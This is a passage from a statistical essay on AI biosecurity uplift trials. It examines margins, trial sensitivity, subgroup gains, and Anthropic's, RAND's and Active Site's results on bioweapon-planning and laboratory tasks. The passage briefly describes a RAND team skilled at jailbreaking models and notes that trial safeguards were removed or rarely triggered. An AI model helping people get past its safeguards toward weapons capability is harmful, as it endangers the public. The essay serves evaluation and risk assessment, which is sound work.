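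The Los Alamos report also recommends starting from an explicit threat model, which describes the attacker and their motives and resources. It argues that the definition of uplift should follow from that description. For an unskilled person working alone, uplift might mean completing the protocol with poor materials. For someone trying to poison a particular target, it might mean producing a certain amount of purified toxin. Each case would need its own outcome and margin.

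### Margins chosen after the data

If researchers choose a margin after seeing the results, the test can become meaningless. Campbell and Gustafson (2020), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, give what they call a pathological case. A researcher computes a 90% interval from −0.2 to 0.5 and then sets the margin at 0.51, so the data pass the test. Any other data would also pass, because the researcher would have adjusted the margin to fit, so the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is 100%. Anyone who now proposed a margin of 2.5 for the Active Site trial would be suspected of fitting the margin to the results, because a published interval already shows which margins would pass.

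Campbell and Gustafson argue that the margin must be independent of the data, and that fixing it in advance is only the easiest way to guarantee this. They describe a trial of the inhaled insulin Afrezza that was meant to show superiority and failed. The manufacturer had not set a non-inferiority margin, but the FDA accepted that the drug was not inferior, because the standard margin for insulins was already a difference of 0.4% in a measure of blood sugar, and the trial's upper bound on that difference was 0.3%. If AI evaluation had a standard margin, researchers could apply it to old trials in the same way.

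A margin fixed in advance can still be too wide. Two large trials compared the blood thinner ximelagatran with the standard drug, warfarin, and met their margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and related events. An FDA advisory committee judged that margin too wide, and the agency refused to approve the drug, partly because of possible liver damage.

A developer that sells a model and sets the margin for its safety trial has an incentive to choose a wide margin. Campbell and Gustafson recommend that an independent party set it, as regulators often do for drugs.

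The alternative is to report the tightest margin that the data support, without giving a verdict. For the Active Site trial, the data exclude ratios above 2.2 at the one-sided 5% level. Readers can compare 2.2 with the margin they think is right. This result would reassure someone who worries only about a threefold gain, but not someone who worries about a doubling.

This avoids the problem of choosing a margin to get a pass, but Campbell and Gustafson cite a warning that a second, identical trial would confirm the tightest margin only about half the time. That margin is the first trial's own upper bound, so if the true ratio is about what the first trial observed, half of the repeats will have a higher upper bound and fail to meet the margin.

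In a different part of AI research, Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked the models whether anything had changed. They scored about 50.07% on a measure for which guessing gives 50%. This was not significantly better than chance, and Ferrara also used an equivalence test to show that any advantage over guessing was below 0.15 percentage points. The test drew on thousands of paired runs, so its result is far more precise than any human trial is likely to achieve.

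### Showing that the trial could have found uplift

A low upper bound can also result from a badly run trial. If people in the AI arm rarely use the model, or never learn to use it well, the two arms will have similar results however much the model could have helped. These flaws shrink the measured effect, which hurts a researcher who hopes to find one in a superiority trial but helps a developer who hopes to find none in a margin test.

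In medical research, assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A non-inferiority trial of a painkiller shows little if the patients were barely in pain. Likewise, an uplift trial needs evidence that it would have detected uplift if the model had provided any.

Suppose that a fraction f of the AI arm uses the model well and the rest gain nothing from it, while a fraction c of the baseline arm uses AI against the rules. If the model multiplies a good user's chance of success by R, the trial will tend to observe a ratio of

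(1 + f(R − 1)) ÷ (1 + c(R − 1))

In the Active Site trial, 60% of the AI arm uploaded at least one image, and four of the 76 people in the baseline arm admitted to some use of AI, which broke the rules. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that only the people who uploaded images used the models well, and that the four in the baseline arm gained as much as the uploaders. A threefold gain for good users would then produce a ratio of about 2 between the arms. By the same arithmetic, the trial's upper bound of 2.2 for access to AI would correspond to an upper bound of about 3.5 for people who use it well.

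The four rule-breakers probably gained less than that, since they reported using AI in at most a quarter of their sessions. The image figure may also be a poor guide, because Hong and colleagues found that neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted success at cell culture. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio for heavier use was 0.71 to 2.73, so the analysis could have missed a substantial relationship. Cloning and virus production had too few successes to test.

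The trial was well run in most respects. Participants attended 37 of 39 sessions on average, and the researchers blocked AI tools on the baseline arm's devices and network. The AI arm succeeded faster at cell culture, which is some direct evidence that the trial could detect an effect, but the researchers had no such evidence for the core sequence.

The Los Alamos pilot shows how easily a trial can lose sensitivity. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and make the bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and each person had two attempts.

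| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed them within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The gain was threefold on the first attempt but had fallen to 1.5-fold by the end. One reason is that experts helped anyone in either group who got stuck. This was sensible for a pilot meant to observe people at every stage, but it would tend to hide uplift, since people without a useful model need an expert's help most. The task was also too easy for a test of uplift, because when 40% of the baseline arm succeeds, even a perfect model can raise success only 2.5-fold. The 95% interval for the ratio in the confirmed results runs from about 0.4 to 5.5, so the pilot couldn't exclude even a fivefold gain.

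The report recommends tasks that almost nobody in the baseline arm can complete. Such tasks make uplift easier to find, because even a few successes with the model would stand out. But they are poorly suited to showing that uplift is negligible, because a trial in which nobody succeeds cannot put an upper bound on the ratio. A margin test needs a task that a fair number of people can complete without AI but that still leaves room for improvement.

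As a rule of thumb, the report suggests a sample size equal to the inverse of the probability that an attacker would give up on the model after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the AI arm should have at least 100 people, so that researchers can see successes that occur about 1% of the time. But with 100 people and a 1% success rate, there is a 37% chance of seeing no successes. The rule also ignores the baseline arm, which researchers need to tell whether a success was due to the model.

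Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift studies, and several described problems that would reduce sensitivity. One said cheating is likely to be much more common than in a drug trial, because a patient in the control group probably can't get the drug. Another expected a complete novice at using AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. A third noticed that the same model had started refusing more requests, and warned that a provider can change a model during a study without telling the researchers.

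Active Site knew when the models in its trial changed. Participants got access to GPT-5 about six weeks into the eight-week trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The upper bound on uplift therefore applies to a mixture of mostly older models, and it could be too low for either of the two newer ones.

The interviewed researchers suggested that developers could guarantee access to a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. They also suggested that those running a trial could give everyone AI training, keep the two arms physically apart, and hold an "amnesty" at the end so that participants who broke the rules can confess without a penalty.

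These steps make a trial more sensitive, but they don't show that it is sensitive enough. To check, researchers could add a third arm that receives help already known to work, such as a correct protocol and an experienced coach. If the coached arm does no better than the baseline arm, the trial can't detect uplift, and a low upper bound for AI is little evidence that its uplift is negligible. The coached arm could be small. If coaching raised success from 6.6% to 40%, which is about what Active Site had expected from AI, 30 coached people would almost certainly be enough to show it.

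Ferrara also trained a model to notice alterations and gave it the same test as the other models. It correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, which rules out the explanation that the test was too crude to find anything.

But even a sensitive test covers only the outcome it measures. One of Ferrara's models gave the same yes-or-no answer in every run, so its answers couldn't distinguish altered runs from unaltered ones, but its stated confidence partly did. An uplift trial that counts only completions could likewise miss help that makes people faster or gets them further. Zhang and colleagues' fourfold gain shows that comparing novices with AI to novices with the internet can detect large uplift on computer-based biology, but not that a laboratory trial would have detected large uplift.

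### When the internet itself contains AI

The meaning of a margin also depends on the baseline. Active Site blocked every AI tool it knew of, including the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. This makes the effect of AI easier to isolate, but few people still use an internet without these tools. If Active Site had left the summaries in place, the baseline arm would have received some of the help that the trial was meant to measure, and the ratio would have moved towards 1.

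The right baseline depends on the question. A comparison with an AI-free internet measures how much AI has added in total, which matters to a government that wants to know whether attacks have become easier. A comparison with today's internet measures how much one more model adds, which matters to a company deciding whether to release it. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that studies of AI coding assistants face the same choice, since programmers had autocomplete before the assistants appeared.

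Evaluators can miss a large total uplift if they use the second comparison repeatedly and treat each result as reassurance about the total. Suppose that every new model raises novices' success 1.5-fold over the one before, and that each developer runs a trial large enough to show that this increase is less than a doubling. Every model passes, but after five generations novices' chances have risen 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6-fold, from 6.6% to about 50%. Another interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Drug researchers face a similar risk when each new treatment only has to be not much worse than the last.

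Reflection's trial has a similar flaw because it compared the company's model only with another AI model. It would be just as likely to find no difference if both models helped a lot as if neither did. The company concluded that neither offered material uplift, but supporting that conclusion requires a comparison with people who have no AI.

To guard against drift, researchers could keep an AI-free arm as long as they can enforce it, even if they also compare a new model with its predecessor. They could also repeat the same tasks in every trial and publish each arm's success rate, so that readers can see absolute performance rise. The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted agreed conventions for baselines and control groups, and asked researchers to state which existing technology the model is supposed to improve on.

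A rising baseline eventually makes a margin on the ratio of success rates useless. Once half of the baseline arm succeeds, no model can more than double the success rate, so every model falls within a margin of 2, even one that lets everybody succeed. Researchers would then have to set the margin on the difference in success rates, or on the odds ratio, which has no such ceiling. They could also choose a harder task, but then they could not compare the results with those of earlier trials.

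## Gains for a few people or tasks behind a null average

A margin test limits how much a model helps people on average. But the average can stay low even if the model helps a few people enormously. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed at a task without AI. With AI, one novice in 20 has a 50% chance of succeeding, and the others still have a 5% chance. The success rate for the whole group is then

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% = 7.25%

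If everyone in a group starts with the same chance of success, and 5% become ten times as likely to succeed while the rest don't change, the group's average success rate rises only 1.45-fold. That 5% then accounts for about a third of the group's successes.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7.25%, a one-sided test would need about 1,400 people per arm, roughly 18 times as many as Active Site had. In a margin test against a doubling with 1,900 people per arm, the model would pass about 80% of the time, and that would be the correct result because the true ratio is 1.45. Even a model that guaranteed success for one novice in 20 would raise the average only to 9.75%, which is less than double.

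If Active Site's participants had included a minority like this, the AI arm would have had fewer than two extra completions of the core sequence, too few to notice in a trial with four completions in one arm and five in the other.

Whether a hidden minority matters depends on who attempts attacks. If attackers resembled the people in the trial, the number of successful attacks would rise 1.45-fold, and the average would be the right measure. But people who persist with an attack may be unusually good at getting help from a model. If half of all attackers belonged to the minority, their average success rate would rise from 5% to 27.5%. The model would then have made attackers 5.5 times as successful, yet it would have passed a trial with ordinary novices.

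### Why a trial cannot identify who was helped

Each participant in a two-arm trial works either with AI or without it, so researchers never learn how that person would have done in the other arm. The trial would therefore produce the same kind of data whether every novice's chance of success rose from 5% to 7.25%, or one novice in 20 gained much more and the rest gained nothing.

The success rates do put limits on the share of people helped, meaning those who would succeed with AI and fail without it. If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ is the rate without it, that share is at least p₁ − p₀ (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. Statisticians call these Fréchet bounds. In Active Site's cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the baseline arm succeeded, so the share helped lies between 13.5% and 44.7%. The table shows how these success rates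 fit both extremes.

| Type of person | Fewest people helped | Most people helped |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without AI | 55.3% | 24.1% |
| Succeeds only with AI | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Succeeds only without AI | 0% | 31.2% |
| Fails with or without AI | 31.2% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, AI helps nearly half of all novices and harms nearly a third. That is probably far from the truth, but the success rates don't rule it out. The rates are also estimates, and the 95% interval for the difference in cell culture success runs from −1.8 to 28.1 points, so the smallest possible share of novices helped might be zero.

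For the core sequence, the same calculation gives a range from 0% to 5.2%. At the upper end, all four people who finished with AI needed it, and everyone who could have finished without AI would have failed with it.

Researchers can narrow the range by assuming that AI never causes someone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The share of people helped then equals the difference in success rates. That assumption is hard to defend for the laboratory trial, because Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave wrong advice on the cloning task.

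Numerical scores contain a little more information than passes and failures. If a model added the same amount to everyone's score, the scores would be equally spread out in both arms, so a wider spread with AI suggests that it helps some people more than others. In RAND's study, the variance of the scores was 0.99 among the eight teams with a model and 0.34 among the four teams without one. The ratio of the variances was 2.9, but with so few teams it would have to be about 9 to be significant. The teams also worked on different scenarios with two different models, which could have affected the spread.

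The most direct solution is to test the same person many times, with and without AI. This works for short questions but not for a skill like cell culture, which people cannot unlearn between attempts.

### Interaction tests

If researchers can guess who benefits, they can measure the relevant trait before the trial and then run an interaction test, which compares the effect of AI in one subgroup with its effect in another. The null hypothesis is that the two effects are equal.

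These tests need a lot of people. Suppose there are n people in each arm and the standard deviation of their scores is σ. The standard error of the average effect is √(2σ²/n). If the participants fall into two equal subgroups, each subgroup has only n/2 people per arm, so the standard error of its own effect is √(4σ²/n). The standard error of the difference between the two subgroup effects is

√(4σ²/n + 4σ²/n) = √(8σ²/n)

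which is exactly twice the standard error of the average effect. Because precision improves with the square root of the sample, detecting a subgroup difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many. A trial with 80% power to detect the average effect has only about 30% power to detect a subgroup difference of the same size.

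A trial has much more statistical power if the gain is concentrated and researchers know which people or tasks to test. In the invented example, the minority's success rate rises by 45 points, and a trial could detect this with about 15 of them per arm. Since they are one in 20, researchers would have to screen about 600 novices to find 30 of them. That is much easier than running a trial with 2,800 people, but it is hard to know which trait to screen for.

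In Active Site's study, Hong and colleagues tested four possible moderators, which are factors that might change how much AI helps. They tested these only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The table shows how AI's effect on the odds of success changed with each standard deviation increase in the factor. A value of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means that AI helped less as the factor increased.

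| Factor | Multiplier on AI's effect (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 0.90 |
| Prior biology experience | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 0.27 |
| Prior experience with AI | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 0.12 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 (0.27 to 1.65) | 0.38 |

None of these results is significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include large differences. Overall, AI multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8. If that effect is multiplied by 0.57 for each standard deviation of prior experience with AI, then AI roughly tripled the odds for people one standard deviation below the average and had almost no effect for people one standard deviation above it. It would be surprising if the people least familiar with AI gained most, and the result may well be chance. But the tests had 80% power only if AI's effect changed by a factor of about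 2.7 or more per standard deviation, which is larger than its average effect.

The results for nonverbal reasoning show why an interaction test is better than checking each arm separately. People with higher reasoning scores did significantly better in the baseline arm (p = 0.020) but not in the AI arm (p = 0.075). However, the odds ratios were almost identical (1.95 and 1.84), and the interaction test found no sign of a difference. The differing p-values are therefore not evidence that AI makes reasoning ability less important.

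The participants were also too similar for the tests to cover a wide range of people. All were novices, and their average reasoning score was about 115 on a scale where the general population averages 100. Only 127 of the 153 took the reasoning test, which Active Site gave at the end of the study. YouTube searches differ from these traits because people made them during the trial, and having AI may have changed how often they searched.

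The trial therefore gives little reason to think that AI helps all novices equally. Most people succeeded at cell culture even without AI, so a null result on that task is weak evidence about who might gain from AI at virus production.

Heavier AI users did not do significantly better at cell culture either, although use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). But people choose how much to use a model, and those who are stuck probably ask more questions, which could hide a benefit from heavy use.

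### RAND's three additional teams

RAND looked for differences between kinds of people more simply, by adding three teams with unusual expertise to one of its four scenarios. Two, called crimson cells, had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The third, the black cell, lacked biological and operational experience but was very experienced with language models and skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer questions it is supposed to refuse.

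| Team in scenario 3 | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Crimson cell | none | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| Black cell | none | none | 5.24 |

The crimson cells had the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams, and the black cell had the highest. These scores don't establish that a model is useless to beginners but powerful for someone who can jailbreak it. RAND had no internet-only teams with the same backgrounds, so it could not measure uplift for either type. The crimson cells might have done even worse without a model, as Mouton and colleagues acknowledge, and the black cell might have done just as well.

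The black cell's records suggest the second possibility. According to Mouton and colleagues, its jailbreaking skills did not influence its performance, and its strong biology score came mainly from careful reading of the academic literature. Its score is also not directly comparable with the others. The team started and finished late, so only four experts instead of eight marked its plan, and they did not hold the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.5 points on average. If its score had fallen by as much, it would have been about 4.7, and an ordinary team with model A would have scored highest.

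One team of each type is too few to show much. The eight ordinary teams with a model averaged 3.30, with a standard deviation of about 1.0, so we would expect a ninth such team to score between about 0.8 and 5.8 95% of the time. All three additional teams scored within that range. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between teams mattered more than access to a model, partly because of the contrast between these three teams. Testing this would take several teams of each type, with and without a model.

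### Large gains on computer-based tasks

The effect of AI can vary between tasks as well as between people. Zhang and colleagues studied biology tasks done on a computer and found a far larger uplift than any in the laboratory trial. The ten participants from outside the sciences, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, in alternation. Most of the 47 with scientific backgrounds did one long coding task in a single arm.

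The eight task sets covered virology troubleshooting, work with human pathogens, molecular biology, general laboratory research skills, open-ended biology problems, a broad exam at the frontier of human knowledge, coding for biology, and a virology design challenge. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the design challenge.

The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the risk ratio is closer to 3.5, with an interval from about 2.4 to 5.3. This is still strong evidence of uplift, since the whole interval lies above 2.

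People with AI scored higher on seven of the eight sets. The table shows some of the results, with rough intervals for the ratios. The first two intervals assume that one person in each arm answered each question and that the answers were independent. The third assumes that about 15 people did the coding task and that each either passed or failed.

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio (rough 95% interval) |
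|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 (1.7 to 17) |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 (1.5 to 11) |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 (0.8 to 29) |
| Long virology challenge | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 (not significant) |

The intervals for single tasks are too wide to rank the tasks by uplift. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the same ten people answered all the multiple-choice questions. In another coding task, nobody in either arm scored any points, which is a floor effect.

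The long virology challenge found no significant overall difference between people with and without AI, but results varied across its six parts. People with AI scored significantly higher on the fourth part, while people without it did better on the second, third and fifth. With about 15 participants, the overall comparison had 80% power only for a difference of around 1.5 standard deviations, so the null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI did not help because they had given every participant the key research paper, so the task required reading rather than a literature search. They also accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

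Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that have expert results. They scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% in virology troubleshooting, and 41.3% against 31.0% on human pathogens. In molecular biology, experts scored higher, with 32.5% against 25.3%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The comparison shows that AI can make up for a lack of training on these questions if the novice has more time, but it doesn't show that novices have become as capable as experts.

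A blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with AI assistance, objects that 17% accuracy is still low and that only the long virology challenge was sensitive enough to trigger safeguards. It concludes that the study could show little about bioweapons. The first objection is fair, because five out of six answers were still wrong. The second goes too far, since questions about troubleshooting virology and handling human pathogens are clearly relevant to misuse. But it does weaken Zhang and colleagues' finding that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, because participants would have had no difficulty with safeguards that their questions never triggered.

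There are other reasons for caution. Some participants found questions from the broad exam posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for it early. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which real novices would lack.

### Why the laboratory results were so different

The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Active Site's 95% interval for the core sequence goes up to 2.62, and the interval for the computer tasks starts at about 2.4 when expressed as a risk ratio, so they overlap slightly. In an interaction test that treats the studies as two subgroups, the ratios differ by about 2.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.03). The difference is probably real, but the studies differed in so many ways that the test cannot show what caused it.

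The nature of the work is a more likely explanation than better models, because both studies relied largely on the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On many of the computer tasks, the best model alone scored higher than novices with AI, for example 49.2% against 25.3% in molecular biology. Novices could therefore have done better by copying the model's answers, which isn't possible at a laboratory bench.

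The internet was also a better substitute for AI in the laboratory. Participants in both of Active Site's arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills such as sterile technique and judging cell health more easily by watching a demonstration than by reading. If so, the baseline arm already had much of the help it needed.

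Wrong answers may also do more damage in a laboratory. In the computer study, each answer counted separately, so a novice who got one in six right still earned some credit. A laboratory task takes a series of correct decisions, and novices are poor at spotting mistakes. When people with AI told Zhang and colleagues they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

However, relative gains multiply over a series of steps. If AI raised accuracy from 5% to 17% on each of two independent steps, the chance of getting both right would rise from 0.25% to 2.9%, nearly a twelvefold gain. In a trial with 77 people per arm, about two would succeed with AI and probably none without it, a difference that would not be significant under Fisher's exact test. Some of the gap between the studies may therefore come from differences in their power to detect uplift.

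Time is another possible explanation, and *Novice Uplift?* attributes its large effect mainly to generous time limits. Both arms had the same limits, so time alone cannot create uplift, but scores with AI improved over time on most task sets while scores without it hardly changed. The laboratory participants had far longer (about 150 hours), so a shortage of time does not explain their result.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by giving the same novices both written and laboratory tasks. If people who gained a lot on written questions about cell culture gained nothing at the bench, the obstacle would be manual skill or turning advice into action.

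### Measuring the top of the distribution

Researchers worried about a capable minority can compare the best performers in each arm instead of the averages. They can estimate a quantile effect, the difference between the two arms' scores at the same percentile, such as the score that 5% of each arm exceeds. They can also count how many people pass a high threshold, as OpenAI did with its cut-off of 8 out of 10.

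The best measure depends on how the gains are distributed. Suppose scores follow a bell curve. AI could raise the scores of one person in 20 by three standard deviations and help nobody else, or it could raise everyone's score by 0.15 standard deviations. The average gain is the same in both cases, but the number of people per arm needed for 80% power is very different.

| Measure compared | One person in 20 gains a lot | Everyone gains a little |
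|---|---|---|
| Average | about 670 | about 550 |
| Median | about 4,700 | about 860 |
| 95th percentile | about 470 | about 2,500 |
| Share scoring two standard deviations above the baseline average | about 300 | about 3,700 |

Counting high scorers takes fewer than half as many participants as comparing averages if the gains go to a few people, but almost seven times as many if the gains are spread evenly. Medians are a poor choice for safety tests because they barely move when a few people gain a lot.

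The best single performer is a less reliable measure, because the highest score depends on one person or team and tends to be higher in larger groups. In RAND's main comparison, the best plan scored 5.11 and came from a team with a model, while the best internet-only plan scored 4.32. But eight teams had a model and four did not, so a team with a model would have written the best plan two times out of three even if the model were useless. A top score can show that somebody with a model reached a dangerous level, but it can't show that the person needed the model to get there.

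Zhang and colleagues plotted the average score of the top half of performers alongside the average for everyone. Comparing the top halves is fair if both arms are divided in the same way, but a gain for one person in 20 would still be diluted in an average over half of the participants. Active Site's main outcome was stricter, because only about 6% of participants completed the core sequence. This made it suitable for detecting gains among a capable minority, but nine completions were too few to reveal such gains.

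As with a margin, researchers need to choose the percentile or threshold before they see the data.

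## Anthropic's planning trials and their numerical cut-offs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs trials in which people write plans or protocols related to biological weapons, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trials involve no laboratory work. Anthropic has usually compared the results with numerical cut-offs that it set beforehand, rather than relying mainly on a p-value. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for the other six, although OpenAI had published its own studies in 2024.

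The results help Anthropic decide which safeguards a model needs under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model reaches the ASL-4 threshold if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

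### The trial of May 2025

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic described a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

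| Group | Average score | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic wrote that, based on its threat analysis, a ratio above 5 would mean a model created significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. It gave these numbers without the calculation behind them. It also noted that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which requires practical skill, materials and persistence, and that keeping a similar cut-off for a written test was therefore conservative.

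Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was also in the acceptable range, but close enough to the cut-off that Anthropic judged it could not rule out ASL-3 and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, whether or not they had used Claude.

### An interval for a ratio of two averages

Whether "close enough" was the right judgement depends on how precisely a trial this small can measure a ratio. The earlier formula for a risk ratio works only for counts of successes. For two average scores, A with the model and B without it, the delta method gives an approximate standard error for the logarithm of the ratio:

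√((SE of A ÷ A)² + (SE of B ÷ B)²)

The error in the ratio depends on the relative error of each average, so an error of the same number of points matters more in the smaller average. In this trial, the control group accounts for about 86% of the variance in Opus 4's ratio. An unusually strong or weak control group also shifts the ratios for both models in the same direction.

The card does not define the ± figures. They could be standard deviations of the individual scores, half-widths of 95% confidence intervals or standard errors of the averages. The table shows the 95% interval under each reading, assuming nine people per group.

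| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 (ratio 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The reading in the bottom row is very unlikely. If 13 points were the standard error, individual scores would have a standard deviation of about 39 points. For a group that averages 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, that is close to the largest possible, and most people would have to score almost nothing and a few almost full marks. Both of the other readings are plausible. The intervals are slightly too narrow because the multiplier of 1.96 assumes larger groups. A bootstrap, which recalculates the ratio from thousands of random resamples of the participants, would avoid some of these approximations, but it requires each person's score.

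Opus 4's interval includes the 2.8 cut-off under every reading, so the trial could not show that the model's uplift was below it. Anthropic was right not to treat the estimate of 2.53 as a pass.

Whether Sonnet 4's interval falls below the 2.8 cut-off depends on what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations, the whole interval is below 2.8. If they are half-widths, the interval extends to 3.0, and even the more lenient one-sided bound is about 2.8. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the final one. It planned more testing but did not expect this to change its decision.

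### The ceiling

Nobody can score more than 100%. If the control group averages 25%, the ratio cannot exceed

100 ÷ 25 = 4

so no model could have reached Anthropic's upper cut-off of 5 in this trial, even if everyone who used it had written a perfect plan. In general, a trial can reach a cut-off of M only if the control group scores less than 1/M. A cut-off of 5 requires a control score below 20%, and a cut-off of 2.8 requires one below about 36%.

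Anthropic's alternative upper cut-off was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, a term it did not define. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible gain was 75 points. If it means an average score of 80% with the model, a ratio of 3.2 would have been enough to reach it.

The ceiling also weakens the argument that using a real-world cut-off for a written test is conservative. The real chance that an untrained person succeeds with a biological weapon is presumably tiny, so it could rise tenfold or more, while the ceiling keeps the ratio of two rubric scores from rising that much. A ratio of 2.5 on the written test could therefore go with a much larger real-world ratio, or a much smaller one if the hands-on work is the main obstacle. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift on an evaluation translates into real uplift and relied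 on a probabilistic model for its best estimate.

A stronger control group lowers the ceiling further. Anthropic's policy measures success relative to the tools available in 2023. People who used the internet in 2025 may have had better ones, including AI summaries in search results.

Measuring the share of the remaining gap that a model closes avoids this problem. The control group fell 75 points short of a perfect score. Opus 4 closed 51% of that gap (38 points), and Sonnet 4 closed 23% (17 points).

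### Fixed cut-offs and significance tests

A significance test against "no uplift" would have been of little use here. Opus 4's gain was at least four standard errors and Sonnet 4's was between two and three, so both might well have been statistically significant. Using a cut-off on the size of the gain allowed Anthropic to treat the two models differently.

A fixed cut-off also gives a developer no reason to keep a trial small, because having fewer participants makes the ratio noisier but does not lower it on average.

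Comparing only the observed ratio with a cut-off ignores noise. As with Amazon's 10% criterion, a model exactly at the limit would score below it in about half of all trials. To limit that error to 5%, Anthropic would have to require an observed ratio of at most about 2.1 if the ± figures are standard deviations, or about 1.75 if they are half-widths.

That rule would require larger groups. If a model's true ratio were 2, a trial would need between 20 and 45 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the ratio is below 2.8. Adding people to the control group would help most, because that group contributes most of the noise.

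The meaning of the cut-off also depends on how the trials are graded. When Deloitte updated its rubric, Anthropic had to restate the ratio for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as 1.53.

### Trials with experts

By November 2025, Anthropic was using ASL-3 safeguards for its strongest models, so it had to determine whether a model had reached the ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the task and a rubric with 18 possible critical failures.

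Anthropic had registered two cut-offs. An average score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the group with the model, would be an important signal of increasing capabilities. Anthropic called both cut-offs highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

The table combines these results with those Anthropic published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Each control score is the score with the model divided by the corresponding ratio.

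| Model and time allowed | Score with the model | Control score | Ratio | Share of the gap closed | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 14% | 9.57 |
| Opus 4 (2 days) | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 31% | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 (4 days) | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 50% | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (3 days) | 0.52 | | | | 6.6 |

Opus 4.5's ratio was 0.03 below the cut-off of 2. Anthropic's description of the trial does not give the group sizes or any measure of error. If each group had nine people, and their scores had the 13-point standard deviation I assumed for the May trial, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. With groups of that size, the ratio would have passed 2 if one person using Claude had scored 10 points higher.

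Different time limits make the two trials' ratios harder to compare. Both groups had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the extra time raised the control group's score. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but a higher control score makes the same ratio harder to reach. Doubling the control score required 0.55 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.68 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Between the two trials, the gain in points grew from 0.22 to 0.33, while the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97.

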